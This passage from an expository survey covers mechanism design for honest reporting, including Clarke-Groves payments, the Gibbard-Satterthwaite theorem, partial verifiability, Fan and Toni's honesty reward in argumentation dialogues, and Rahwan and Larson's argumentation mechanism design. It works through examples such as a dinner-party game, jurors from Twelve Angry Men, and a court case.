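Agent i's report cannot change the last term, so the agent does best when the designer chooses the outcome that maximizes the sum in the first bracket. The designer will choose that outcome if i reports truthfully, so truthful reporting is a dominant strategy. When a single object is for sale, the winner pays the second-highest bid.

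Suppose three neighbors consider building a footbridge that costs 100 and is worth 50, 40 and 30 to them. The total is 120, so they should build it. Under these rules, each pays the cost minus what the other two say the bridge is worth to them, which comes to 30, 20 and 10. The third neighbor can't reduce her payment of 10 by claiming the bridge is worth only 15 to her. If she claims it is worth 5, nobody builds it and she loses a net gain of 20.

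But the payments add up to only 60, so someone else has to cover the other 40. The Royal Swedish Academy describes this as the main drawback of such mechanisms. In other cases, the mechanisms can raise too much money, and returning the surplus to the participants would remove their reason to be honest. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found payments that do balance, but honesty is then guaranteed to be best only when everyone else is honest, and some people would rather not take part once they know their own values.

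These payments would also work for the dinner party if the spouses' payoffs were amounts of money. Each matching meal is worth 3 to the couple in total. If a mediator chose meat and red wine, the husband would pay 1, because his wife would get a meal worth 1 to her when she could otherwise have had one worth 2. She would pay nothing, and both would end up with 1. If she exaggerated her liking for fish, she would get the fish dinner but pay 1, and still end up with 1. She would also gain nothing by hiding her preference, although hiding it benefited her in the dialogue without added rewards.

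### Without payments

A designer who can't use payments has far fewer options. In an example from Conitzer and Walsh, three voters choose among A, B and C. The option with the most first-place votes wins, and ties go to the alphabetically first option. One voter supports A and another supports B. The third likes C best, then B, then A. If she votes honestly, A wins the three-way tie, so she does better by voting for B, which then wins.

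A different voting rule would fix this example but fail in others. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Satterthwaite (1975) proved that the problem is general. Suppose a rule always picks a single winner without using chance, each of three or more options can win, and voters may rank the options in any order. Then either one fixed voter always gets her favorite, or some voter will sometimes gain by misreporting. Gibbard derived this from a broader theorem that covers procedures with any kind of message, so replacing the ballot with a long conversation doesn't avoid the problem. A mediator who doesn't use payments could make honesty a dominant strategy for the couple only by letting one spouse decide or by ruling out two of the four meals in advance.

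There are ways around the theorem, but each has a drawback. One is to limit the preferences agents can have. If three people want the room at 18, 20 and 23 degrees, and each prefers temperatures closer to their own, the designer can choose the middle request. The person who wants 23 changes nothing by asking for 30, and by asking for 15 she would bring the temperature down to 18. The rule no longer guarantees truthful reports if people's preferences don't follow this pattern. Another way is to draw one voter at random and follow her wishes. Nobody gains by lying then, but the designer ignores everything the other voters know.

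Conitzer and Walsh also discuss voting rules under which finding a successful lie is computationally hard in general. This offers limited protection, because many cases can still be easy.

### When the truth limits what an agent can say

So far, we have assumed that any agent can imitate any other, but evidence can make some imitations impossible. In *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, Green and Laffont (1986) studied agents whose true type limits the messages they can send, and found that the revelation principle can then fail.

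*Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information* (Strausz, 2017) reproduces their counterexample, which has three types and two outcomes. It is easier to follow as a story about job applicants whose referees can be persuaded to exaggerate by one grade.

| Applicant's true ability | Letters she can get | What the employer wants |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low or middle | Reject |
| Middle | Middle or high | Hire |
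| High | High | Hire |

Every applicant wants the job. The employer can achieve her goal by hiring only those who bring a "high" letter, which applicants of middle ability will get and those of low ability can't. But this works only because the middle applicants overstate their ability. If the employer wanted everyone to bring an accurate letter, she would have to hire people with "middle" letters. Applicants of low ability can get those too, so no truthful mechanism of this kind produces the same outcome.

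The earlier proof fails at the step where the designer lies on the agent's behalf. If the employer treats a "middle" letter as a "high" one, she gives low applicants the benefit of a letter they could never have obtained. Green and Laffont identified the condition that prevents this, the nested range condition. It requires that if one type can pass for a second, and the second for a third, then the first can also pass for the third.

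Evidence that agents can hide but not fabricate meets this condition. Someone with three favorable documents can pass for someone with two, who can pass for someone with one, and the person with three can also show just one. If agents can only withhold evidence, the designer therefore needs to consider only mechanisms that make full disclosure their best choice. *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020) analyzes this kind of evidence.

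Strausz argues that the principle also holds in the letter example if the employer treats what applicants say separately from what they show. She could ask them to state their ability and then demand a "high" letter from anyone who says middle or high. The middle applicant can then truthfully say "middle" and hand over her inflated letter. The employer is no worse off, but she must be able to decide which evidence each applicant presents, or have a penalty that deters applicants of every type from presenting the wrong evidence.

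Without such powers, even finding a good mechanism can be difficult. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves that when the revelation principle fails, finding the best mechanism is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. The problem remains NP-hard even when there are only two outcomes and all agents want the same one. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, encounter the same difficulty with debaters who can use only the arguments available in the true state of the world.

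### What has to come from outside the report

The designer's task is easier with the bidder, the neighbors and the couple because what they want depends on what they know. A bidder who values the painting at 100 will accept a price that a bidder who values it at 50 will refuse, so a suitable price can separate them. Fan and Toni's honesty reward also relies on the agents' own preferences.

Suppose a builder wants a contract that is worth 10 to him whether or not the ground is sound. He is more like Sally when she wants the demanding job whatever her ability. If his reward depends only on what he tells the client about the ground, the answer that pays more on sound ground also pays more on unsound ground, so no choice of rewards can make him strictly prefer the truth in both cases. The same problem arises with a debater who is paid only to win. The reward has to depend on something that varies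 with the truth, not only on the agent's report.

The client could make the builder's payoff depend on whether the building later cracks. Suppose cracks appear with probability 0.1 on sound ground and 0.6 on unsound ground. The builder gets a contract worth 10 to him only if he says "sound", but he must then pay 30 if cracks appear. Saying "sound" is worth 10 − 3 = 7 to him when it's true and 10 − 18 = −8 when it's false, so he does best to be honest. If he could pay at most 15, the lie would be worth 10 − 9 = 1, and he would tell it. Danau and Vinella (2018) study designs that use signals arriving after the report and limit how much the agent can lose. Proper scoring rules apply the same idea to reports of probabilities.

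If the client can't wait, she could ask for evidence, such as a soil sample that only sound ground could produce. She could also ask a rival builder who has surveyed the same site. But if the rival gets the contract whenever he persuades her that the first builder is wrong, he will say so whatever the ground is like. His objection is informative only if it is easier to make, or more convincing, when it's true. That usually requires him to have evidence too, or the client to be able to judge his argument.

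Her remaining option is a witness whose information is correlated with the builder's, such as an independent surveyor. She could pay the surveyor and the builder only when their reports agree, provided the builder values the payment more than what he could gain by lying. Each then does best to be honest if he expects the other to be. But their reports would also agree if both always said "sound", so the client again faces the problem of multiple equilibria. Peer prediction methods try to make such comparisons reward honesty more reliably. *Mechanism Design with Private Communication* observes that organizations seldom give people contracts that depend so heavily on what their peers say.

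## A reward for honesty built on top of the underlying game

Fan and Toni's honesty reward relies on a dialogue so restricted that each spouse's only meaningful choice is whether to reject the dinner under discussion. The reward requires no later evidence or second witness.

### Rules, assumptions and contraries

The dialogue uses assumption-based argumentation, a formal way of reasoning with claims that hold unless something defeats them. Its rules specify which statements a conclusion follows from, and a rule with no conditions is a fact. An assumption is a statement that anyone may use without proof. Each has at least one contrary, a statement that would defeat it.

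Fan and Toni's *Agent Strategies for ABA-based Information-seeking and Inquiry Dialogues* uses two jurors from the film *Twelve Angry Men* as an example. Both hold the rule that the boy is innocent if the trial has not proven him guilty, and both may assume that it hasn't. The contrary of this assumption is that the trial has proven him guilty, which the testimony of either of two witnesses would establish if the witness were believable. Each witness's believability is also an assumption. Juror 8 knows that the second witness contradicted the first, which is enough to discredit the first. He also holds the rule that the second witness isn't believable if she has poor eyesight, but only juror 9 knows that she does, so neither juror could clear the boy alone.

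An argument is a chain of rules that leads to a claim, together with the assumptions it rests on. One argument attacks another if its claim is the contrary of one of the other's assumptions. A set of arguments is admissible if its members don't attack one another and the set attacks every argument that attacks one of its members. A claim is admissible if an argument in such a set supports it. Once the jurors pool what they know, "the boy is innocent" is admissible, because they can answer both arguments for his guilt.

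The encoding of a game is simpler. For each pair of moves, the agents may assume that the pair is jointly best, and the contrary of that assumption is that it isn't. Both agents know the rules that establish the contrary. A pair is not jointly best if either spouse gets more from some other pair. For equilibria, the rules compare a pair only with those in which one spouse has switched and the other hasn't. The facts that these rules need are private. The husband's five are that he prefers meat and red wine to each of the other three dinners, and fish and white wine to each of the two clashing ones. The wife has five of her own. Fan and Toni prove that a pair is jointly best exactly when the assumption that it is jointly best is admissible given everything both agents know, and they prove the same for equilibria.

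The jurors could answer an attack by attacking one of its assumptions. The couple can't answer a stated preference this way because it rests on no assumptions. A single preference is therefore enough to defeat a claim for good, which gives each spouse a veto.

### The dialogue about one pair

The couple's conversation about whether meat and red wine is an equilibrium translates directly into this system. The husband's opening becomes three statements: the claim, the assumption that it is true, and the contrary that would defeat it. Each question becomes a rule with a missing fact. For example, one rule says that the pair is not an equilibrium if he would rather have fish with the red wine. Only the spouse whose preference is at issue can supply the missing fact, and since neither has such a preference, both pass. The dialogue produces one argument, which succeeds because nothing attacks it.

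The dialogue about whether the same pair is jointly best begins the same way but needs more rules, because each spouse might prefer any of the three other dinners. After the couple have stated all six rules, the wife adds the fact that she gets more from fish and white wine, which completes an attack on the assumption. Both then pass, and the dialogue ends with the pair rejected.

The legal moves permit lies, so honesty depends on an agent's strategy, which Fan and Toni had defined in their earlier paper on the jurors. A truthful agent states only rules, assumptions and contraries that it holds. A thorough agent is truthful and never passes while the rules of the dialogue still allow it another truthful statement. Each statement has to respond to an earlier one, which keeps irrelevant facts out. Juror 9 also knows that the second witness is blonde, but no rule connects her hair to the verdict,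 so he never mentions it.

The honest strategy in the dinner party is to be thorough. Fan and Toni proved that when both agents are thorough, a claim is admissible given what they have said exactly when it is admissible given everything they know between them. Fan and Toni's *A General Framework for Sound Assumption-based Argumentation Dialogues* links successful dialogues to admissible claims. Together with the encoding, these results mean that honest agents who hold a dialogue about any pair will get the right answer.

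### The reward

If the dialogue accepts the claim pair, each agent's utility is its payoff from that pair in the underlying game. If the dialogue rejects the pair, each agent gets its honesty reward, W, which is its second-highest distinct payoff. W is drawn from all the agent's payoffs in the game when the dialogue is about jointly best pairs, but when it is about equilibria, W is drawn only from the payoffs the agent could get by changing its own move while the other agent keeps to the claim pair. At the dinner party, the wife's payoffs are 2, 1 and 0, so her W is 1 when the question is whether a pair is jointly best, and her husband's W is also 1.

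Fan and Toni's proof that honesty is dominant covers four cases, depending on which agents get their highest payoff from the claim pair. An agent that gets less than its highest payoff has a real objection and would be dishonest to hide it, while an agent that gets its highest payoff has no objection and would be dishonest to invent one.

| Claim pair is best for | Both honest | Only agent 1 dishonest | Only agent 2 dishonest | Both dishonest |
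|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents | Accept | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Agent 2 only | Reject | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Agent 1 only | Reject | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Neither | Reject | Reject | Reject | Accept |

The dinner party has no pair of the first kind, but Osborne's game of matching on C or B does. In that game, matching on C gives each player 2, and W is 1. If both are honest, the dialogue accepts the pair and each gets 2, while a false objection from either would leave both with 1.

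Fish and white wine is an example of the second case, with the husband as agent 1. He has a real objection, and stating it gets him 1. Hiding it also gets him 1, either from W if his wife invents an objection or from the dinner itself if she doesn't. She has no real objection. Being honest gets her 2 if he hides his objection and 1 if he states it, while inventing one always gets her 1. Meat and red wine is the same case with the spouses swapped. The clashing meals belong to the last row. Each spouse gets 1 if either objects and 0 if both keep quiet.

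So an agent never does worse by being honest in any of these cases. A pair it should reject is worth at most v₂ to it, which is no more than W, and a pair it should accept is worth v₁, which is more than W.

The size of the reward matters a good deal. If W is below v₂, an agent may face a pair worth exactly v₂ and gain by letting it through, which is why Fan and Toni rule out anything lower. They don't give an upper limit, but it is easy to find by thinking of W as what an agent receives for using its veto. A self-interested agent will veto pairs worth less than W to it and spare pairs worth more. An honest agent vetoes every pair except those worth v₁. The two policies agree as long as

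v₂ ≤ W ≤ v₁.

If W were 0.5, the wife would hide her objection to meat and red wine, a dinner worth 1 to her. If W were 3, she would invent an objection to fish and white wine, the dinner she likes best.

Fan and Toni set W at the bottom of this window. With W = 1, the wife gets 1 whether she admits that she would rather have fish and white wine or keeps quiet. The reward removes her reason to hide the preference but gives her no reason to disclose it. The definition of a dominant strategy allows such ties, so the theorem is correct, but an agent with even a slight reason to stay silent would do so. With W = 1.5, she would get 1.5 for disclosing and 1 for hiding, and she would still rather accept fish and white wine, which is worth 2. A designer who knows the window should therefore choose a value strictly inside it.

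The utilities also depend only on whether the dialogue accepts the pair. A wife who prefers fish and white wine to meat and red could add, falsely, that she prefers meat and white wine too. The dialogue would reject the pair anyway, so the lie would not change her utility. Under the theorem, agents have a reason to get the verdict right, but not to tell the truth in every statement leading to it.

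### When the agents can choose again

In the dinner party's dialogues about equilibria, every W is 0, which is what the spouses would get without an agreement. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a better test. Suppose the two suspects discuss whether mutual silence is an equilibrium. A suspect whose partner stays quiet gets 3 by informing and 2 by staying quiet, so W is 2. She would get the same from mutual silence, so she has no reason to hide that she would rather inform.

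But this calculation assumes that the agents play a pair once the dialogue accepts it. If one suspect is loyal and prefers to stay quiet when he expects his partner to, only his partner has a real objection to mutual silence. If she states it, she gets 2. If she hides it, the dialogue confirms mutual silence as an equilibrium, he stays quiet, and she can then inform on him and get 3. W would have to be at least v₁ to stop her, and at most v₁ to stop agents from inventing objections. That leaves only W = v₁, where every choice is a tie. For dialogues about equilibria, the honesty reward works with any margin only if someone can make the agents play the pair they agreed on.

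### Testing every pair

Each dialogue tests one pair of moves, so finding all the equilibria of a game takes one dialogue per pair. The dinner party needs four. In the dialogue about meat and white wine, the wife suggests that her husband would rather have fish with the white wine, and he confirms it. He suggests that she would rather have red wine with the meat, and she confirms that. The dialogue therefore fails, and the one about fish and red wine fails in the same way. The other two succeed, so the sequence returns exactly the two equilibria, meat with red wine and fish with white wine. If each agent had ten moves, the sequence would need a hundred dialogues.

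An agent's utility for a sequence of dialogues is the sum of its utilities in each dialogue. Since honesty is dominant in each dialogue, Fan and Toni conclude that it is also dominant in the sequence. They therefore conclude that the mechanism returns all the equilibria of the underlying game or all its jointly best pairs, depending on which the agents are looking for.

Adding up the utilities is hard to justify, however, because the couple are giving only one dinner party. In the sequence about equilibria, an honest husband gets 2 for meat and red wine, 1 for fish and white wine, and 0 for each of the other two, for a total of 3. If he falsely objects to fish and white wine, his total falls to 2. Suppose instead that the couple pick one of the confirmed equilibria at random and play it, and that they get 0 if there are none. The table shows each spouse's expected utility in that case, with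 the husband's first.

| | Wife honest | Wife falsely rejects meat and red |
|---|---|---|
| **Husband honest** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 2 |
| **Husband falsely rejects fish and white** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If his wife is honest, the husband raises his expected payoff from 1.5 to 2 by lying, because only his favorite dinner remains in the draw. The same is true for her. If both lie, the sequence confirms nothing and they have no dinner. Honesty is therefore neither a dominant strategy nor an equilibrium.

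The couple could make honesty dominant again by drawing one of the four dialogues at random, instead of one of the confirmed equilibria, and abiding by its result. They would play the pair if the dialogue was successful and take W if it wasn't. Each spouse's expected utility is then a quarter of the sum, so an honest husband expects 0.75 and a lying one 0.5. However, half the time the couple would draw a clashing meal and go without dinner, even though they had just found two dinners that would suit them. They would have to commit in advance to accepting this.

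Sequences about jointly best pairs have a different weakness. With W at 1, honest spouses reject all four dinners and get 4 each. Suppose the wife hides her objection to meat and red wine, and the husband hides his to fish and white. Each loses nothing by hiding the objection, since they give up a W of 1 for a dinner worth 1, and each gets 2 instead of 1 from the dinner the other let through. They end up with 5 each, and the sequence yields two jointly best pairs in a game that has none. This is also an equilibrium, since neither could gain by changing alone, and both prefer it to honesty.

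A higher W would discourage this collusion. At 1.25, each spouse could gain 0.25 by disclosing an objection, so the arrangement would no longer be stable without a promise. Above 1.5, even spouses who trusted each other completely would do better by being honest. Fan and Toni chose the lowest workable reward, which makes this collusion as attractive as it can be.

### Finding the right number

Fan and Toni say that second-price auctions inspired the honesty reward, but leave open whether the two are related. The resemblance is looser than the phrase "second-highest" suggests, because the auction price comes from another bidder's bid, while the honesty reward comes from the agent's own list of payoffs, which the designer doesn't know.

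She could ask for the list, but agents would then have a reason to lie before the dialogue instead of during it. An agent that knew what the list was for would overstate its second-highest payoff. If the husband claimed that his was 3, he would get 3 for every rejected dinner, so by objecting to all four he would get 12 from a sequence that should have given him 4. Similarly, users in Kolumbus and Nisan's model gain by entering false costs into their own programs.

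The designer only needs a number that lies between every agent's second-highest and highest payoffs, not the exact list of payoffs. If she knows that everyone at a dinner club values their favorite menu at $80 or more and every other menu at $50 or less, a reward of $65 will work for all of them. She can plausibly find such a number when people have one clear favorite, but this is much less plausible in a game with many moves, where the best two outcomes may have nearly equal payoffs.

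Another possibility is to check the agents' reports against one another. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) elicits agents' preferences and capabilities with peer prediction, which scores an agent by how well its report predicts another agent's report. In one of its examples, agents have type H or type L. An H agent believes there is a 2/3 chance that the other agent is also H, while an L agent is certain that the other is H. The mechanism turns each reported type into the corresponding forecast and scores it against the other agent's report. If the other agent is truthful, an H agent expects a score of 5/9 for reporting H and 1/3 for reporting L, so it does better by telling the truth. Nobody seems to have applied this to the honesty reward, and it works only if an agent's type is evidence about the other agent's type. If the husband's tastes gave him no clue about his wife's,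 every report he could make would produce the same forecast and get the same score.

### What Fan and Toni left open

Fan and Toni end their paper by asking, among other questions, how to estimate W and whether other utilities could ensure honesty. Clarke and Groves's payments are one way to ensure honesty when choosing a dinner, but they select the dinner with the highest total value and don't identify equilibria. Fan and Toni had already tried different utilities for other kinds of dialogue in *Mechanism Design for Argumentation-based Information-seeking and Inquiry*.

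One remaining question about the underlying game is whether argumentation could find pairs that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other pair would make one agent better off without making the other worse off. The rules would be easy to write, but showing that a pair is not Pareto optimal takes information from both agents. No single agent would have a veto, so the proof that honesty is dominant would no longer apply.

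Fan and Toni also ask about mixed strategies, in which players choose their moves at random with set probabilities. Leaving these out is a gap because some games have no other equilibria. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't, so for any pair of moves the agents discuss, the loser would have done better by switching. If the agents discussed all four pairs honestly, they would reject every one and find no equilibrium.

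*Representing Pure Nash Equilibria in Argumentation* (Yun, Vesic and Oren, 2020) is the closest later work on the encoding, and extends it from two players to any number. Every combination of moves is an argument that attacks every other combination, since only one of them can happen. Statements about which move a player should choose, given what the others do, can cancel some of these attacks, and comparisons of payoffs determine which of those statements survive. A combination belongs to a maximal admissible set exactly when it is an equilibrium. The number of arguments grows roughly in proportion to n·mⁿ⁺¹ for n players with m moves each. Yun and colleagues want to use the encoding to explain equilibria to people who don't know game theory, so their system starts with all the payoffs and doesn't need to make anyone honest. They too leave mixed strategies and Pareto optimality for later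 work.

Fan and Toni treat the dialogue as if both agents chose their whole strategies at the same time, and they ask what would change if the agents took turns. Very little changes for a single dialogue, because an agent with a real objection can secure W by stating it, whatever the other has said, and an agent without one can never gain by inventing one.

Taking turns matters more in a sequence of dialogues, because agents can react to what happened in earlier ones. Suppose the couple discuss whether meat and red wine is jointly best, and then whether fish and white is, and the husband has decided to hide his objection to the second if and only if his wife hid hers to the first. With W at 1, she gets 1 from the first dialogue whatever she does. She gets 1 from the second if she was honest in the first, and 2 if she hid her objection. Honesty isn't her best reply to his strategy, so it isn't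 dominant. Fan and Toni's result for sequences therefore holds only if agents can't make their conduct in one dialogue depend on another.

Games of this kind are also hard to analyze. In *Strategic Argumentation*, Governatori, Maher and Olivieri (2021) study disputes in which two parties with private arguments take turns, as in a trial. They suggest treating such a dispute as a game in which each party is first dealt its arguments at random and everyone can see every move after that. Finding the equilibrium can be extremely complex. Even if a party knew all of its opponent's arguments, finding a winning strategy would be PSPACE-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Making honesty a dominant strategy has the advantage that agents can play well without solving the game. Governatori and colleagues, however, regard hiding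 arguments as a legitimate part of strategy and don't want to discourage it.

Other research on argumentation still leaves out incentives. *Disagree and Commit* (2025), which measures how much agents in a dialogue agree, assumes that the agents don't act strategically and names this assumption as a key limitation.

The most useful work on the couple's problem, finding an equilibrium when payoffs are private, comes from outside argumentation. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2015) considers a mediator who can ask players about their payoffs and suggest a move to each, but can't make payments or force anyone to do anything. If she computes an equilibrium from the reports and suggests it, she runs into the same problem as the couple's random draw, because a player who misreports can steer her to a different equilibrium, or to an equilibrium of the wrong game.

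Their solution is to compute the equilibrium in such a way that no single report has much effect on what the mediator suggests to everyone else. One of their examples is traffic, where each driver wants the quickest route and the delay on a road depends on how many others use it. The mediator simulates drivers switching to better routes in turn, but she works from deliberately blurred counts of the cars on each road. A driver who lies then gains at most

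η + U(ε + δ + β),

where η is how far the suggestions are from an exact equilibrium, U is the highest possible payoff, ε and δ measure how much one report can shift the suggestions to others, and β is the chance that the computation fails. This holds whatever the other drivers' destinations are, provided that they report honestly and follow the suggestions. The limit shrinks with the fourth root of the number of drivers, so sixteen times as many drivers roughly halve it. For large games without this structure, Kearns and colleagues need a mediator who can verify what the players tell her.

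Their method doesn't guarantee exact honesty or make honesty a dominant strategy, but it needs neither an honesty reward nor prior knowledge of the payoffs. It requires a large number of players, so that one player's move hardly affects anyone else. It therefore doesn't fit the dinner party, where the wife's choice of wine decides whether her husband gets 2 or nothing.

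## Argument dialogues: rewarding disclosure or restricting the arguments

The honesty reward doesn't deter lies that leave the verdict unchanged. A year before proposing it, Fan and Toni tried rewarding disclosure itself. They studied inquiries, in which two agents pool what they know to settle a question, and dialogues in which one agent seeks information from the other. The agents exchange the same kinds of statements as the couple but have different utilities.

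In an inquiry, an agent loses 1 point for each relevant item it holds that isn't in the dialogue, and 1 point for each item in the dialogue that it doesn't hold. An item is a rule, an assumption or a contrary, and it is relevant if it bears on something already in the dialogue.

In the *Twelve Angry Men* example, thirteen items bear on whether the boy is innocent. Jurors 8 and 9 both hold nine of them. Only juror 8 holds another three, including the rule that poor eyesight would discredit the second witness, and only juror 9 holds the last, that the witness has poor eyesight.

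| What the jurors say | Juror 8's utility | Juror 9's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Both disclose everything relevant | −1 | −3 |
| Juror 9 hides the witness's poor eyesight | 0 | −4 |
| Juror 9 discloses everything and invents one more fact | −2 | −4 |

Fan and Toni prove that it is a dominant strategy for each agent to disclose everything relevant that it holds and nothing else. Juror 9, for example, loses 1 if he hides what he knows and 1 if he makes something up.

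However, these utilities also penalize an agent for what the other one says. Juror 9 gets −3 for an honest inquiry because juror 8 has told him three things he didn't know, which is an odd penalty in an inquiry. This penalty also weakens the theorem. If juror 9's statements are fixed, juror 8 can't do better than disclose everything. But juror 9 can bring up the witness's eyesight only once juror 8 has stated the rule that makes it relevant. If juror 8 hides that rule, he loses 1 for withholding it but avoids losing 1 for what juror 9 would have added, so he is indifferent between hiding and disclosing it.

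Suppose instead that juror 9 had inferred the witness's poor eyesight from two items: she wears glasses, and people who wear glasses have poor eyesight. If juror 8 stated his rule, juror 9 would add both items, and juror 8 would lose 2 instead of 1. Juror 8 would therefore do better to hide the rule, and the dialogue would fail to clear the boy. The designer can fix this by penalizing each agent only for items it holds but withholds and for items it states but does not hold. An honest agent then gets 0, the highest possible utility, however the other agent responds.

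Small changes to the utilities can change what agents have reason to disclose. In another version of inquiry, the agents want only to find all the arguments for a claim, and they lose nothing by leaving out objections. If the claim is that the trial has proven the boy guilty, juror 8 can explain how the witnesses' testimony supports it without mentioning that one witness contradicted the other. He would still be following the strategy that Fan and Toni prove dominant, despite withholding relevant information.

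### Who could pay for disclosure?

To calculate these utilities, someone has to know what an agent knows in order to count the relevant items it didn't mention. A designer who knew that would seldom need the dialogue. One exception is an experimenter who gave the agents their information and can check what they left out, but nobody could reward juror 8 this way in a real jury room.

The alternative is that nobody pays, because the agents already want to disclose what they know. This is closer to what Fan and Toni intend, since they choose utilities to match the agents' motivations in each type of dialogue and call these utilities natural. On this reading, the theorem describes how agents who share the purpose of an inquiry should talk, but not how a designer can get honesty from agents who would rather mislead each other.

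This defense is plausible for inquiries, in which both sides want to know the answer, but less convincing for information-seeking dialogues. Fan and Toni take their dialogue types from a classification by Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe, in which participants in an information-seeking dialogue may aim to gain, show or hide knowledge. Fan and Toni's utilities don't account for an agent that wants to hide something.

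In 2012 they had also applied mechanism design to persuasion and proved that a truthful and thorough strategy is dominant under specific conditions. But persuaders usually want their own side to win, and a designer who can't change that needs another way to make them truthful.

### Accepting and defeating arguments

Iyad Rahwan and Kate Larson started a line of research they call argumentation mechanism design, which takes the agents' preferences as given. They assume that agents care about which arguments a judge accepts, and ask when the judge's method of evaluating arguments is enough to make the agents honest.

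Their work uses abstract argumentation, which Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. It ignores the content of arguments and records only which arguments defeat which others. Awad, Caminada and colleagues (2016), in *Pareto Optimality and Strategy Proofness in Group Argument Evaluation (Extended Version)*, use a murder case with three arguments:

- A: The suspect is innocent and should go free.
- B: Evidence places him at the crime scene, so he isn't innocent.
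- C: At the time of the crime, a witness saw someone who looked like him in a bar.

B defeats A. Suppose for now that C is conclusive, perhaps because the witness knows the suspect well, so that C defeats B and nothing defeats C. Under the grounded semantics, the judge first accepts every argument that nothing defeats, which here is only C. She then rejects every argument that an accepted argument defeats, which here is only B, and repeats the process with the remaining arguments. Nothing that remains defeats A, so she accepts it too.

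In Awad and colleagues' own version, the witness might have seen someone else, so B and C defeat each other. Every argument now has a defeater, so the judge accepts none of them. Grounded acceptance is a cautious rule that accepts only arguments that are undefeated or that undefeated arguments ultimately defend.

### When hiding an argument pays

*Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation* (Rahwan and Larson, 2008) proposes a mechanism in which all agents reveal arguments at the same time and the judge applies grounded acceptance to everything revealed. Agents can hide arguments but not invent them, because an outside verifier checks whether an agent could really make each argument and removes any agent caught cheating. Rahwan and Larson compare this to a court that discards all the evidence of a witness who commits perjury.

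They assume at first that each agent wants the judge to accept as many of its arguments as possible, like a politician who loses face whenever one of her points fails. In their example, one agent holds arguments 1, 4 and 5, and two others hold one each, 2 and 3. Argument 1 defeats 2, 2 defeats 3, and 3 defeats both 4 and 5. If everyone reveals everything, the judge accepts 1 and 3, so the first agent has one argument accepted. If it hides argument 1, the judge accepts 2, 4 and 5, so it has two accepted.

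The goal of winning as many arguments as possible is unusual. In the later paper *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé instead assume that each agent has one focal argument it wants the judge to accept. The agent cares about its other arguments only if they help with that one. The paper's main example is abstract, but it can easily be recast as a trial in court.

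| | Argument | Who holds it | What it defeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The fingerprint expert was abroad on the day of the alleged bribe | Defense lawyer | 2 |
| 2 | The expert took a bribe | Journalist | 3 |
| 3 | The expert found the defendant's fingerprint at the scene | Prosecutor | 4 |
| 4 | The defendant was never at the scene | Defense lawyer | None |

The lawyer's focal argument is argument 4. If he reveals that the expert was abroad, the judge rejects the allegation of bribery and accepts the fingerprint evidence, and the lawyer loses. If he keeps quiet, the judge accepts the allegation, rejects the fingerprint evidence and accepts that the defendant was never there. The judge has then discredited an innocent expert, although the lawyer has said nothing false.

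Whether or not he reveals argument 1, he loses if the journalist stays silent and wins if the prosecutor stays silent. Hiding it is therefore a dominant strategy for him, so he doesn't need to predict what the others will say.

### Which arguments make honesty safe

Argument 1 hurts the lawyer because it indirectly defeats his focal argument. The chain from 1 to 4 contains three defeats. An odd number of defeats works against the argument at the end of the chain, while an even number defends it. Rahwan and colleagues prove that revealing all its arguments is a dominant strategy for an agent if none of them directly or indirectly defeats its focal argument. The agent doesn't need to know which arguments the others hold, as long as it knows that no odd chain can lead from its own arguments to its focal argument.

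The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the lawyer can also prove that someone mislabeled the fingerprint, which defeats argument 3 directly. He then wins even if he clears the expert, so he has no reason to hide argument 1. Rahwan and colleagues also give an exact condition: if an agent loses when it reveals everything, it must also lose when it hides any of its arguments, whatever the others reveal. But this nearly restates the result they want, and they acknowledge that it is hard to apply.

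For agents that want to win as many arguments as possible, Rahwan and Larson require that none of an agent's arguments defeats another of its own, even indirectly. They call this condition both necessary and sufficient, but their proof of necessity relies on the example with five arguments. The trial violates the condition because the lawyer's argument 1 indirectly defeats his argument 4. Yet a lawyer with these preferences would have one successful argument whether he revealed everything or hid argument 1, and revealing everything would still be dominant for him. The condition therefore guarantees honesty, but honesty can also be dominant in some cases that violate it.

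Honesty requires much more without a verifier, because the defense lawyer might now invent the bribe himself if the journalist didn't mention it. To rule this out, Rahwan and colleagues add a second condition, that no argument outside an agent's own set directly or indirectly defends its focal argument. Together, the two conditions mean that agents already hold every argument that could help them and none that could hurt them. But a designer who knew the full set of possible arguments could then work out, without asking, which of the arguments bearing on an agent's focal argument the agent held, so there would be little left to learn from honest reports.

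The designer therefore still needs to know about the agents when she restricts the arguments. To reward disclosure, she has to see what each agent knows. If she relies on the judge's rules instead, she has to be sure that no agent knows anything that could damage its own case, but people who want to win an argument often know such things.

### A less cautious judge

Grounded acceptance often leaves a dispute undecided, as in the murder case when B and C defeat each other. The preferred semantics instead selects the maximal admissible sets (admissible sets are the self-defending sets that Fan and Toni also use). The murder case has two maximal sets, B alone and A together with C, and the judge has to pick one.

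Pan, Larson and Rahwan's *Argumentation Mechanism Design for Preferred Semantics* shows that no fixed rule can always make this choice without favoring particular agents or arguments. If two agents each hold one argument and the arguments defeat each other, only their names distinguish them. The judge can avoid bias by choosing at random, but this creates a new reason to hide arguments. In one of the paper's examples, an agent holds a focal argument and a second argument that doesn't defeat it, even indirectly. If the agent reveals both, the judge chooses among three sets, one of which contains the focal argument. Hiding the second argument leaves two sets, one of which contains the focal argument, so the agent's chance of winning rises from 1/3 to 1/2 when the judge chooses each set with equal probability.

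Pan and colleagues can guarantee honesty here only under the much stronger condition that no path of defeats, followed in either direction, connects an agent's other arguments to its focal one. Those arguments then cannot affect whether it wins. The weaker condition is enough again under the ideal semantics, which accepts the largest self-defending set contained in every preferred set. This makes disclosure more reliable but leaves more disputes undecided. In the murder case, the two preferred sets have nothing in common, so a judge who follows the ideal semantics accepts nothing.

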